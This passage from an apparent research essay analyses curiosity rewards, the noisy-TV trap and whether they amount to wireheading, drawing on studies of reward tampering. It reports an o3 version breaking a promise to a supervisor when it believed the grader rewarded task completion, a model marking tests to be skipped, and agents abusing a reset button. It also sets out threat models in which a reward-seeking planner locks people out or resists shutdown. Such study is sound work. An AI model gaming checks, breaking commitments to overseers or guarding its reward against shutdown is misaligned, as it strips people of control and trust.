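
A better standard is whether the predictor becomes as accurate as its data allow. The designer relies on the predictor to learn from true observations and to keep what it learns. An agent that projects noise gives the predictor images that no longer show the surroundings, and one that wipes the memory destroys what the predictor has learned. An agent that watches the TV does neither, and its predictor ends up with the correct odds for what the TV will show.

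An agent also fails this standard if it keeps earning reward by walking between two rooms because its small predictor forgets each room while learning the other. The agent only walks, but its reward would stop if someone restored the predictor's lost knowledge. This is close to reward function tampering and resembles the detour around the user in the grid world. A TV could have a similar side effect if a small predictor forgot the maze while training on random pictures. The maze would then give reward again when the agent returned. Watching the screen would still be reward gaming, but the reward earned later in the maze would come from a damaged predictor.

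### Habits and plans

The agent that walks between two rooms may not know that its predictor is forgetting anything, and Everitt and Hutter's definitions don't require it to know. Under these definitions, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward, however it reasons. An agent can therefore tamper out of habit. Its intentions matter more for predicting what it will do when circumstances change.

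In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training does not usually produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without planning ahead. Savinov and colleagues trained their agents with one of these methods, PPO.

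On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training mainly strengthens the computations it uses to recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later work out that pressing a button delivers reward, but this gives it no reason to press the button. Doing so would only train the robot to press it again, and the robot would put away less rubbish.

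The agent that kept firing fits this account well. Shots led to large prediction errors, so training made shots more likely, and the policy didn't need to represent the predictor or the reward. If engineers had frozen the policy and switched off the curiosity reward, an agent acting from habit would have kept firing, while one that planned for reward and knew it was off would have had no reason to.

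Turner's argument makes deliberate wireheading look less likely, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to avoid curiosity traps. It assumes that the agent develops other aims before it finds the reward button, and Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. A curious agent may try the remote control within its first few minutes, and every press produces reward. Any action rewarded early in training can become a habit, whether or not it is tampering.

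Paul Christiano, a researcher who replied below the essay, expects training to favour policies that choose actions because they lead to reward, since these will tend to outperform policies that only try to complete the task. Christiano thinks an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. They don't match near a noisy TV, where a policy that pursues reward scores higher than one that pursues learning. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, prefers a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

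Another objection is that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that plans. An answer in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates this with two levers, where only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. A network with a memory, trained in the same way on many such switches and shown its past rewards, changes levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights are frozen, because it has learned a procedure for finding reward. The same test would work at the TV. If the screen jammed on one channel, a frozen policy that had learned only a habit would keep pressing the button, while one that tracked its reward would soon leave.

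Recent language models show some signs of tracking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and found that it could not finish a coding task without it.

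The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. The test can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't contradict everything in Turner's essay, which left open how pretraining might change the argument. Unlike a maze agent, a language model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

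Exploiting a reward doesn't require this kind of awareness. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests to be skipped. The model may do this from a narrow habit, without reasoning about how the grader works.

An agent acting from habit and an agent acting from a plan can each get stuck at the TV or tamper with their reward. REALab's third agent tampered by looking only one step ahead, and an agent with an elaborate plan could spend its life at the TV without tampering. But a planner is more likely to move from watching the TV to tampering. It faces an ambiguity like the one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, because every press of the button fits both the explanation that random pictures on the screen bring reward and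 the explanation that random images reaching the predictor do. If it acts on the second explanation, it has a reason to shine noise into its own camera as soon as that would bring more reward than the TV, whereas an agent that had only learned to press the button would keep pressing it.

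## Whether the designer got the objective that was written down

The designer of a surprise reward writes down "maximise prediction error", and the agent at the TV does that. On this view, the designer got the written objective, and the agent is gaming a badly chosen reward, not wireheading. The obvious reply is that nobody wants prediction errors for their own sake. According to premise 2, the designer meant the reward to track learning about the world, so the agent has missed the intended objective.

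### What the formula stands for

Designers of curiosity rewards often state their purpose just before they give a formula. Burda and colleagues wanted a reward that reflected how informative each step was, then defined it as surprise. Schmidhuber's 1991 system looked for situations where it had learned to expect that it would learn something. *CIG* (2026) proposes a newer exploration reward for an agent whose aim is to collect the experience that reveals most about how its environment works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A reward that stays at 2 bits per step forever in front of a TV does not meet that requirement.

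Singh and colleagues turned the relation between a reward and its purpose into a definition. A fitness function F scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, while the agent learns from a separate reward function r. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from r, and the average is over all the environments the agent might face. The definition does not require r to resemble F. The designer (or evolution, for an animal) selects r only for the behaviour it produces.

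In one of their experiments, an agent hunted for worms on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. It couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm, because its model of the world was wrong about where to find food and it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the agent hadn't recently taken from the same place. The agent that learned from it ate about 409.

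The bonus for neglected actions never fades, which is an advantage here because the worms keep moving. So whether a permanent exploration reward is a fault depends on whether it serves the designer's goal. It is a fault at the TV because the designer wanted the agent to learn, and the agent has nothing left to learn there.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. With some of the others, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't take the time to eat. Like the agent at the TV, they did what their reward encouraged but failed to achieve its purpose. This failure can be judged objectively because the researchers had written down the fitness function.

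An earlier study, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), found the same pattern with thirst. Fitness depended only on food, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, so a small penalty for thirst helped. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer but left them with low fitness.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) applied this idea to engineering. They argue that an agent's reward should often differ from its designer's goal, because real agents have limited foresight and imperfect models. In a version of the worm hunt where the agent could see the worm, the extra reward stopped helping once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. They conjecture that an agent without such limits would need only the designer's goal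 as its reward. If so, an intrinsic reward is an aid for a limited agent, and an agent that follows it away from the designer's goal has failed, however well it maximizes the reward as written.

This supports premise 2 but makes it less specific to curiosity. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they relate to success. Even the reward an animal gets from eating is only a predictor of whether the animal will reproduce. When a reward stands in for something else, an agent can earn the reward without achieving that thing, as happened with the score in the boat race.

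### Obedience to the formula

Another weakness of the argument from obedience is that a classic wireheader also maximises the reward it receives. Hibbard describes Olds and Milner's rat as an animal whose action increased its reward. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the observed reward, not the intended one. The cleaning robot that overwrites its score with 1,000 is therefore doing what its learning algorithm rewards.

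A defender could reply that what matters is whether the reward follows the formula, but that test distinguishes watching the TV only from editing the score, not from covering the camera. The robot's formula is 10 minus the number of pieces of dirt, so it can never give the edited score of 1,000. When the robot covers the camera, the program counts no dirt in the image and correctly gives 10.

A curious agent that projects noise into its own lens also maximises the formula exactly as written, because the surprise reward scores whatever observation arrives. If following the formula were enough to show that watching a noisy TV isn't tampering, it would also show that using the projector isn't. The two cases differ because the projector stops the camera from showing the room.

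*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, traces such failures to a common source, which is that training directs the agent towards a signal when the designer wanted something in the outside world. In its example, an agent should put an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The agent might instead make a fake apricot, seize the button, or change how the button's signal reaches it.

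Curiosity fits this account less neatly, because the designer mainly wants the agent to know more, which is a change inside the agent. A fake apricot gives the observer a false belief about the plate, but the TV doesn't give anyone a false belief about the agent's surprise. The designer's mistake was to treat surprise as evidence of learning.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI that gets reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This is wireheading if the designers wanted an honest test. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same behavior from the same software is what they want.

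The TV could change status in the same way. If an engineer wanted a robot to find sources of randomness for encryption keys, a robot that stayed in front of the noisiest screen in the building would have succeeded. Armstrong points out that even a definition of wireheading that covers only agents that set their own reward to the maximum needs the further assumption that we don't want this. Both broad and narrow definitions therefore need something like premise 2, so we can't use that premise to choose between them.

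### An agent with no task

When a maze has a goal, the extrinsic reward shows the designer that an agent watching the TV is failing. But Burda and colleagues gave their game-playing agents no extrinsic reward, and treated game scores only as a proxy for exploration, since the points could be arbitrary. If nobody has given the agent a task, it is less clear what the agent fails to do by watching the TV.

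*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) represents a designer's goals as preferences between possible histories, as the designer observes them. The designer may observe more than the agent does. A designer with no task in mind could still prefer histories in which the agent learns more, but would need a way to measure learning. Area covered is a common measure, but an agent can visit many identical rooms and learn little, or learn a lot from one instrument in a single room.

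Another standard is the concept of curiosity itself. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) surveys research on people, animals and machines and describes five properties of specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. One is that it ceases when satisfied. For example, someone reading a novel may wonder how a dark stain got on a wall, but stops wondering once the book explains it.

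The agent at the TV could be curious even though it never stops watching, because each picture answers the question of what comes next and raises it again, much as each page of a novel does. But its behavior better matches what psychologists call diversive exploration, which relieves boredom or increases stimulation. Ady and colleagues note that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought the motives for this were quite different from curiosity. By this standard, the agent isn't really curious, but the standard can't be used to tell which of two agents has explored better.

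### Whether one history can stand in for another

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a standard for comparing how well two agents explore without reference to a task. Under this standard, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if A's history is enough to produce a convincing imitation of the history B would have had from the same starting point in the same world.

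A procedure called a decoder makes the imitation. It can use random numbers, but nobody tells it which of the possible worlds is the actual one. The error is the gap between the probabilities of the imitated histories and those of the real ones, using the best decoder and measuring in the world where it does worst:

error = min over decoders, max over worlds, of distance(imitation, real history)

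The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. A must be able to make the error as small as required for B's history up to any finite length, but A's own history can be as long as needed. A explores strictly better than B if A can imitate B in this way but B can't imitate A.

Suppose one agent watches the four-channel TV, whose odds are already known, while another explores the maze. A decoder given the explorer's history can imitate the watcher's by picking channels at random with the right odds, but a decoder given the watcher's history can't imitate the explorer's, because the pictures contain no information about where the walls are.

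This standard also covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. For any decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using an imitated history instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error. The designer can therefore say, without naming a task, that one agent explored better than another.

### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues used this standard to test several intrinsic rewards in one small environment. It contains a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display stays off. If it plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on, showing a colour set by a coin toss and a digit that the agent controls with buttons.

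After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At each alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm rings, whichever choice it made. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. The display is much like a noisy TV whose odds the agent already knows.

An agent explores strictly better by inspecting than by playing. If it inspected, its history contains the alarm record, and a decoder can generate the display by tossing coins for the colours. A decoder can't recover the report from the history of an agent that played, because however long the alarm has been silent, the agent has seen the same things whether the alarm will ring later or never. The decoder must therefore give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, in two worlds where the correct reports differ,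 so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

The surprise reward favours playing. At startup, both options give 2 bits, because each produces one of four equally likely observations. If the agent inspects, one of those bits is about the alarm and the other is a random colour, whereas if it plays, both are noise. After that, each display step gives an average of 1 bit if the display is on and nothing if it is off. At a discount factor of 0.99, this difference alone adds up to almost 50 bits.

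Even the alarm gives more reward to an agent that didn't inspect. At the first alarm step, the average surprise is about 0.81 bits after playing and 0.5 bits after inspecting, because the agent that skipped the report is more uncertain. Viteri and colleagues proved that the policies that maximise surprise are exactly those that never inspect, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Short-sightedness therefore makes no difference here, unlike in the choice between the corridor and the TV.

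A count-based reward, which is larger for observations that the agent has seen less often, also fails. In the version they tested, an observation seen N times before gives

r = 1/√(N + 1)

so its first appearance is worth 1 and its hundredth is worth 0.1. There are only four possible observations. An agent that inspects sees the same one at nearly every step, so its reward shrinks quickly, while an agent that plays sees a wider mixture. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting gives a total of at most about 201, but playing and always pressing the same button gives about 337. For any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total skips inspection. The count measures variety, which in this case has little to do with learning.

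Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions could influence a future observation. If the display is on, the agent can use its buttons to set the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence at each display step. It has no influence on the alarm, or on a display that is off. Every policy that maximises either the long-run average or the discounted total therefore skips inspection. The random colours don't cause this failure, because the agent can't influence them and so gets no reward for them. The agent gives up information about the alarm to keep control of a display that it already understands.

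### When rewards for learning succeed

Information gain usually leads to the right choice. An agent that inspects learns immediately what an agent that plays can only learn slowly, so an information seeker inspects at every discount factor between 0 and 1, and for any fixed number of steps.

The exception is when the agent maximizes its total information gain over an unlimited future, without discounting. Every policy then gains 2 bits, all of the agent's initial uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to inspect. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that played gives a later ring a probability of 1 in 1,025, and this approaches zero with further silence. Its uncertainty disappears on average, but if the alarm is due to ring at the thousandth alarm step, the agent will be almost certain of the wrong answer for most of that time. The imitation standard also covers this worst case, whereas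 information gain is an average over the possible worlds.

This problem disappears if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. Viteri and colleagues proved that total undiscounted information gain then increases with every strict improvement in exploration.

Some other rewards for changing beliefs fail even with finitely many worlds. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed two of these for knowledge-seeking agents. The absolute reward adds up the sizes of all the changes in the agent's probabilities, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. Both favour inspecting the alarm. Viteri and colleagues found that they fail when evidence comes in stages.

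In their example there are 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. With no discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
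| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward is the easiest to check. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. One group loses 1/2 in total and the other gains 1/2, so the absolute changes add up to 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore gives 3. Learning everything at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16, from 1/16 to 1, and lowers the combined probability of the other fifteen by the same amount, which gives 1.875.

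The Hellinger and absolute rewards depend on the path the agent's beliefs take, and a path with more steps can give a larger total. They still favour the three bits at any discount factor of 0.9 or more. Without discounting, the expected totals for information gain and the Brier reward depend only on where the beliefs start and end, so splitting up the evidence doesn't increase them.

### A fault in the objective

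Viteri and colleagues worked out the optimal policy for each reward, using exact probabilities for the rewards based on prediction or belief. The failures therefore can't come from a poor learning algorithm or a predictor that is too small, although real agents may have those problems too. A better learning algorithm would only make an agent that maximises surprise skip the inspection more reliably. The results don't predict how a particular agent will behave in training, where it might inspect before it settles on playing.

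This makes premise 2 easier to defend, because an agent with no task can still fail to explore by a standard that doesn't depend on game scores or on anyone's later plans. But the standard has limits. If an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, neither choice is better. The ranking also depends on which worlds count as possible. If the alarm could ring only in the first ten alarm steps or never, an agent that played could wait for the answer and lose nothing by the standard. The designer also has to want exploration, unlike the engineer who wanted a source of randomness.

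Premise 2 is therefore true of most curiosity rewards, but it doesn't make the agent at the TV a wireheader. In the alarm environment, the agent can't interfere with its observations or its reward. The failure there is reward gaming, because everything works as designed and the policy that maximises surprise still explores badly.

Tampering can occur even when the written objective is right. In Everitt and Hutter's grid world, the original reward function matched what the user wanted, but the agent could still gain by flipping a sign. The contrast with curiosity traps isn't complete, because rewarding information gain instead of surprise would also remove the reason to project noise into a camera. But if an agent has exact beliefs and already understands a TV, it has a reason to keep watching only if its written objective rewards something other than learning.

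## Whether the harm from a curiosity trap is bounded

An agent stuck in front of a television wastes its time, which seems a mild failure. A wireheading agent might also fight anyone who tried to shut it down. If curiosity traps really are mild, comparing them with wireheading exaggerates their danger, however similar the two look internally.

"Bounded" can mean three things. The reward from the trap may be capped. The loss on the task may be limited, so that the agent still gets some of its work done. Or the effects on the rest of the world may be limited, so that people outside the maze are no worse off. Any one of these conditions can hold without the others.

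### Payment without end

The total reward from surprise has no general cap over time. The four-channel TV gives an average of 2 bits per step, which comes to 2,000 bits after 1,000 steps and 2 million after a million. Discounting keeps the total finite, at 200 bits for a discount factor of 0.99 and 2,000 bits for 0.999, but that limit comes from how the agent weighs the future, not from the TV. The number of different observations the agent can receive limits the average surprise in a single step, but it doesn't limit the total as the number of steps grows.

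Capping the reward from a trap might protect the task, because an agent that maximises its total reward should do the task if it offers more than the trap can. Some safety researchers favour capped rewards for the related reason that an agent then has less to gain from extreme actions. Metoyer's experiment, from November 2026, is the closest to the noisy TV among those that use a capped reward.

### A reward capped at 0.75

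Metoyer used two small grid-world tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that succeeds earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and the reward is higher if it finishes sooner.

The intrinsic reward works like hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's overall drive is the sum of the squares of its needs:

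D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, so over an episode of T steps the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, leaving the first drive minus the last. Since the last drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does. The same limit holds with discounting.

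The total reward is limited because the reward is negative whenever the drive rises. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step. If an agent satisfies all three and then does nothing relevant for 80 steps, each need rises back to 0.5. The agent loses 0.75 in reward over those steps, and relieving the needs again only recovers that loss. A surprise reward is never negative, so an agent at the TV keeps the reward from each picture.

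Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. Taking it at the first step earns the whole 0.75 at once. Metoyer classes this as tampering with the input to the reward function, because it changes the needs, which are the function's inputs, but not the function itself. The category comes from the 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. The cap still applies because zero is an ordinary value for the drive.

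### Satisfied agents that failed the task

A run counted as a success if the agent solved at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset action and 2 of 80 succeeded with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset action and none of 20 succeeded with it.

The agents that failed chose almost at random among the seven available actions, rather than simply pressing the reset button over and over. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. They pressed reset on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, below the roughly 14% expected by chance, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. Metoyer therefore says that the algorithm failed to learn the task, and avoids saying that it learned to tamper.

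But when Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey policies, they earned 93% to 96% of the cap on intrinsic reward.

Abandoning the task to tamper was a mistake by the agent's own reward, and an ideal agent would have earned much more. An episode without success can't earn more than 0.75 in total, but on each of 200 sampled layouts for each task, Metoyer found a route to success that earned at least 1.46 with discounting. In the best of these routes, the agent presses the reset button once or twice and then gets on with the task. In a simplified grid where the best policy can be calculated exactly, these presses add only 0.012 or 0.048 to the total, depending on how fast the needs grow.

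Metoyer's untested explanation is that a random policy already did too well. It presses reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps the needs low and earns most of what the cap allows. Each press also brings immediate relief, while success is rare, so the many small signals may have outweighed the occasional large one. The logs are consistent with this. Of the 80 DoorKey agents, 79 reached the goal at some point, typically early in training. But 77 of those still failed in the end, and only seven of the 77 had partly learned the task before losing it.

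The reset button made the intrinsic reward worse than useless in one of the DoorKey settings. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. Adding the needs raised that to 20 of 20, and adding the reset button as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Metoyer then charged the agent for each press:

| Cost per press | Successful runs | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
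| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the simplified grid, pressing stops being worthwhile when the penalty for it reaches about 0.011. Metoyer predicted that the trained agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed, which was far too pessimistic.

The loss on the task was close to total even though the reward was capped. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and the button was always within reach. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a capped reward can pull an agent away from its work.

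### From the reset button to the remote control

Metoyer calls the noisy TV the closest earlier example, but points out that prediction-error rewards have no cap, and that Burda and colleagues' maze had neither a verified best policy that still reaches the goal nor a known penalty at which the agent gives up the TV. Staying at the TV may therefore be the best choice under the agent's own reward, whereas staying at the reset button was not. A small penalty restored the task in DoorKey because the button added so little to the highest possible total reward, but a penalty at the TV would have to outweigh the reward for every new picture.

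Using a remote control also differs in kind from wireheading, a term Metoyer reserves for the reset action. An agent with a remote control is closer to the agents that farmed reward by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up.

Farming under the capped reward depended on how fast the needs grew. In one DoorKey setting, no agents farmed at the two slowest rates, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30 per step. Farming didn't benefit the agents. At a still faster rate, those that farmed ended their episodes with an intrinsic total between −1.54 and −1.27, because they kept relieving one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped.

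Metoyer also tried an uncapped reward, a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door opening, including repeats. All 20 agents exploited it, with about 297 pick-ups and an intrinsic total of 77 per episode, roughly a hundred times the cap on the other reward. This setup models the TV better than the reset button does. An agent collecting 77 points from a key has little incentive to pursue a goal worth at most 1 point.

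The size of the available reward still doesn't predict the damage well. A reward worth at most 0.75 ruined nearly every run, while some of Burda and colleagues' agents eventually reached the goal despite a TV that could have rewarded them indefinitely. How quickly the agent finds the easy reward and how rarely it encounters the hard one seem to matter at least as much.

An agent that does nothing useful never loses more than the whole value of its task. For a robot vacuum cleaner that means a dirty floor, but for a robot on fire watch the loss could be very large. In both cases the loss comes from what the agent neglects. The more serious worry about wireheading is what an agent might do to protect its reward.

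### Guarding the source of reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward and then defend that control. Cohen explains the reasoning in a podcast interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Two explanations fit all the agent's past rewards. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, so the agent drops the first explanation and acts on the second.

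From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would object and switch it off, so the plan has to include stopping them. Even when its reward is almost secure, the agent can gain by lowering the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen describes an agent that builds a "fortress" around its reward and would spend energy deflecting comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as a contest for energy that leaves people with none for growing food.

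The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It isn't so strongly biased towards the box explanation that it never considers the camera.
4. An experiment to tell the two apart costs little.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking lasting control exists.
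6. An advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that these assumptions can fail. A program that has only ever played chess would probably never consider that its reward comes from a computer on planet Earth, which breaks the third assumption. An agent that cares about only its next five rewards would not find the experiment worth the reward it gives up, which breaks the fourth. Cohen has also designed a theoretical agent that breaks the second, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone takes care to prevent this.

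One of the podcast's hosts objected that a clever agent would find it easier to edit its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen answered that it would need to do both, because an agent that only set its reward to the maximum would be switched off the next day. That would be a bad plan under any explanation of the agent's past rewards. For the same reason, he doubts that weaker agents would cause smaller versions of the disaster, since an agent that can't take over does better by not trying.

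Cohen also replies to Turner's claim that trained agents do not aim for reward. Cohen argues that an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another can succeed only by treating the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and that such an agent is pursuing the score, whatever we call it. This is convincing for agents that must discover new goals as they go, but less so for an agent that learned one habit in one maze.

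### An agent that wants to stay intact

Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion in a different way. In the second half of their paper, they move their agents into a world that can read and rewrite the agents' code. They also introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a reward seeker that has a delusion box but can still see what is going on outside it. The world can leave the agent alone or turn it into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While its code is intact, the best version of this agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Its reward is therefore 1 while its code is intact and 0 once the world has rewritten it. This is the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents behave identically.

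The prediction seeker ends up in much the same position, but it faces a dilemma because it has to watch for threats, and watching the real world means making prediction errors. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

They argue that the surprise seeker, which gets a reward of 1 for each wrong prediction, has to stay intact by contrast, because the rewritten agent sees only a predictable 0. Staying intact doesn't guarantee surprise, so the agent also has to keep looking for things it can't predict.

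That last step fails if the agent has a good source of noise. Suppose an intact agent can always make its box show one of n equally likely pictures. Its prediction is then wrong with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 3/4 for four pictures and almost 1 for a screen of 200 random pixels. Its expected total is this fraction multiplied by the number of steps for which it expects to stay intact. Because the fraction is fixed, the agent can raise the total only by surviving longer. Under Ring and Orseau's special conditions, a surprise seeker with a random box is therefore a survival agent too.

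Such an agent might not remain curious in the everyday sense. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never tries the action again, so it never learns whether the danger has passed.

### A planner that wants endless surprise

An agent with a TV instead of a box has the TV to protect. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the four-channel TV off for good. The agent could prevent this, perhaps by locking the door, but it would have to spend k steps away from the screen with no surprise. Assume that nobody touches the TV in the meantime. With a discount factor of γ, an unguarded TV is worth 2/(1 − 0.99γ) bits and a guarded one γᵏ × 2/(1 − γ) bits.

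| Discount factor | Unguarded TV | Guarded TV, before the cost of the job | Longest job worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.96 bits | 4 bits | None |
| 0.9 | 18.3 bits | 20 bits | None |
| 0.99 | 100.5 bits | 200 bits | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 182 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,395 steps |

A far-sighted agent in a curiosity trap would work for a long time to prevent anyone from interrupting it, while a short-sighted one wouldn't try. This fits Cohen's view that short horizons are a protection.

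Cohen's third and fourth assumptions, about the two explanations and the experiment between them, are unnecessary here. With the magic box, the danger depends on the agent abandoning the box for the camera, because an agent that kept trying to raise the number on the box would be trying to improve the world. With a TV, the agent has a reason to stop anyone who would end the noise, whether it believes that its reward comes from random pictures on the screen or from random images in its camera. An agent that only games a badly chosen reward, without tampering with anything, could therefore still have a reason to lock people out.

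Some features of curiosity reduce the danger. Noise is easy to generate, so a planner that could carry its own random number generator would have no need to defend a particular television. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that when a person is part of the process that supplies reward, a wireheading agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. A surprise reward needs no human ratings, so the people who would matter to the planner are those who might switch it off or replace its reward with a better one.

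Cohen's agent can never get more than 1 per step, so once it is getting the maximum, it can only make that reward more secure. But the limit on a surprise seeker's average surprise per step rises with the size of its camera, from 200 bits for 200 black or white pixels to 400 bits for 400. If it could attach a larger camera, it would have a use for more equipment as well as more security.

Capping the total intrinsic reward wouldn't remove the incentive to guard the reset button, either. In Metoyer's design the drive can rise as high as 3, so the undiscounted total for an episode lies between −2.25 and 0.75. A planner that might lose its reset button therefore has at most 3 points at stake. A modest penalty on harmful actions could outweigh that small amount, but if locking the door has no downside, the planner still has a reason to lock it.

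The reasoning about guarded rewards applies to a capable planner that wants endless surprise, provided it looks far ahead and has the means to act. The agent in the television maze had learned from trial and error instead of planning, and it could only walk, turn, wait and change the channel. No sequence of those actions could have stopped an engineer from ending the run. Present curiosity traps are harmless because the agents are weak and their environments are closed, not because of the reward.

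### The "maximally curious" AI

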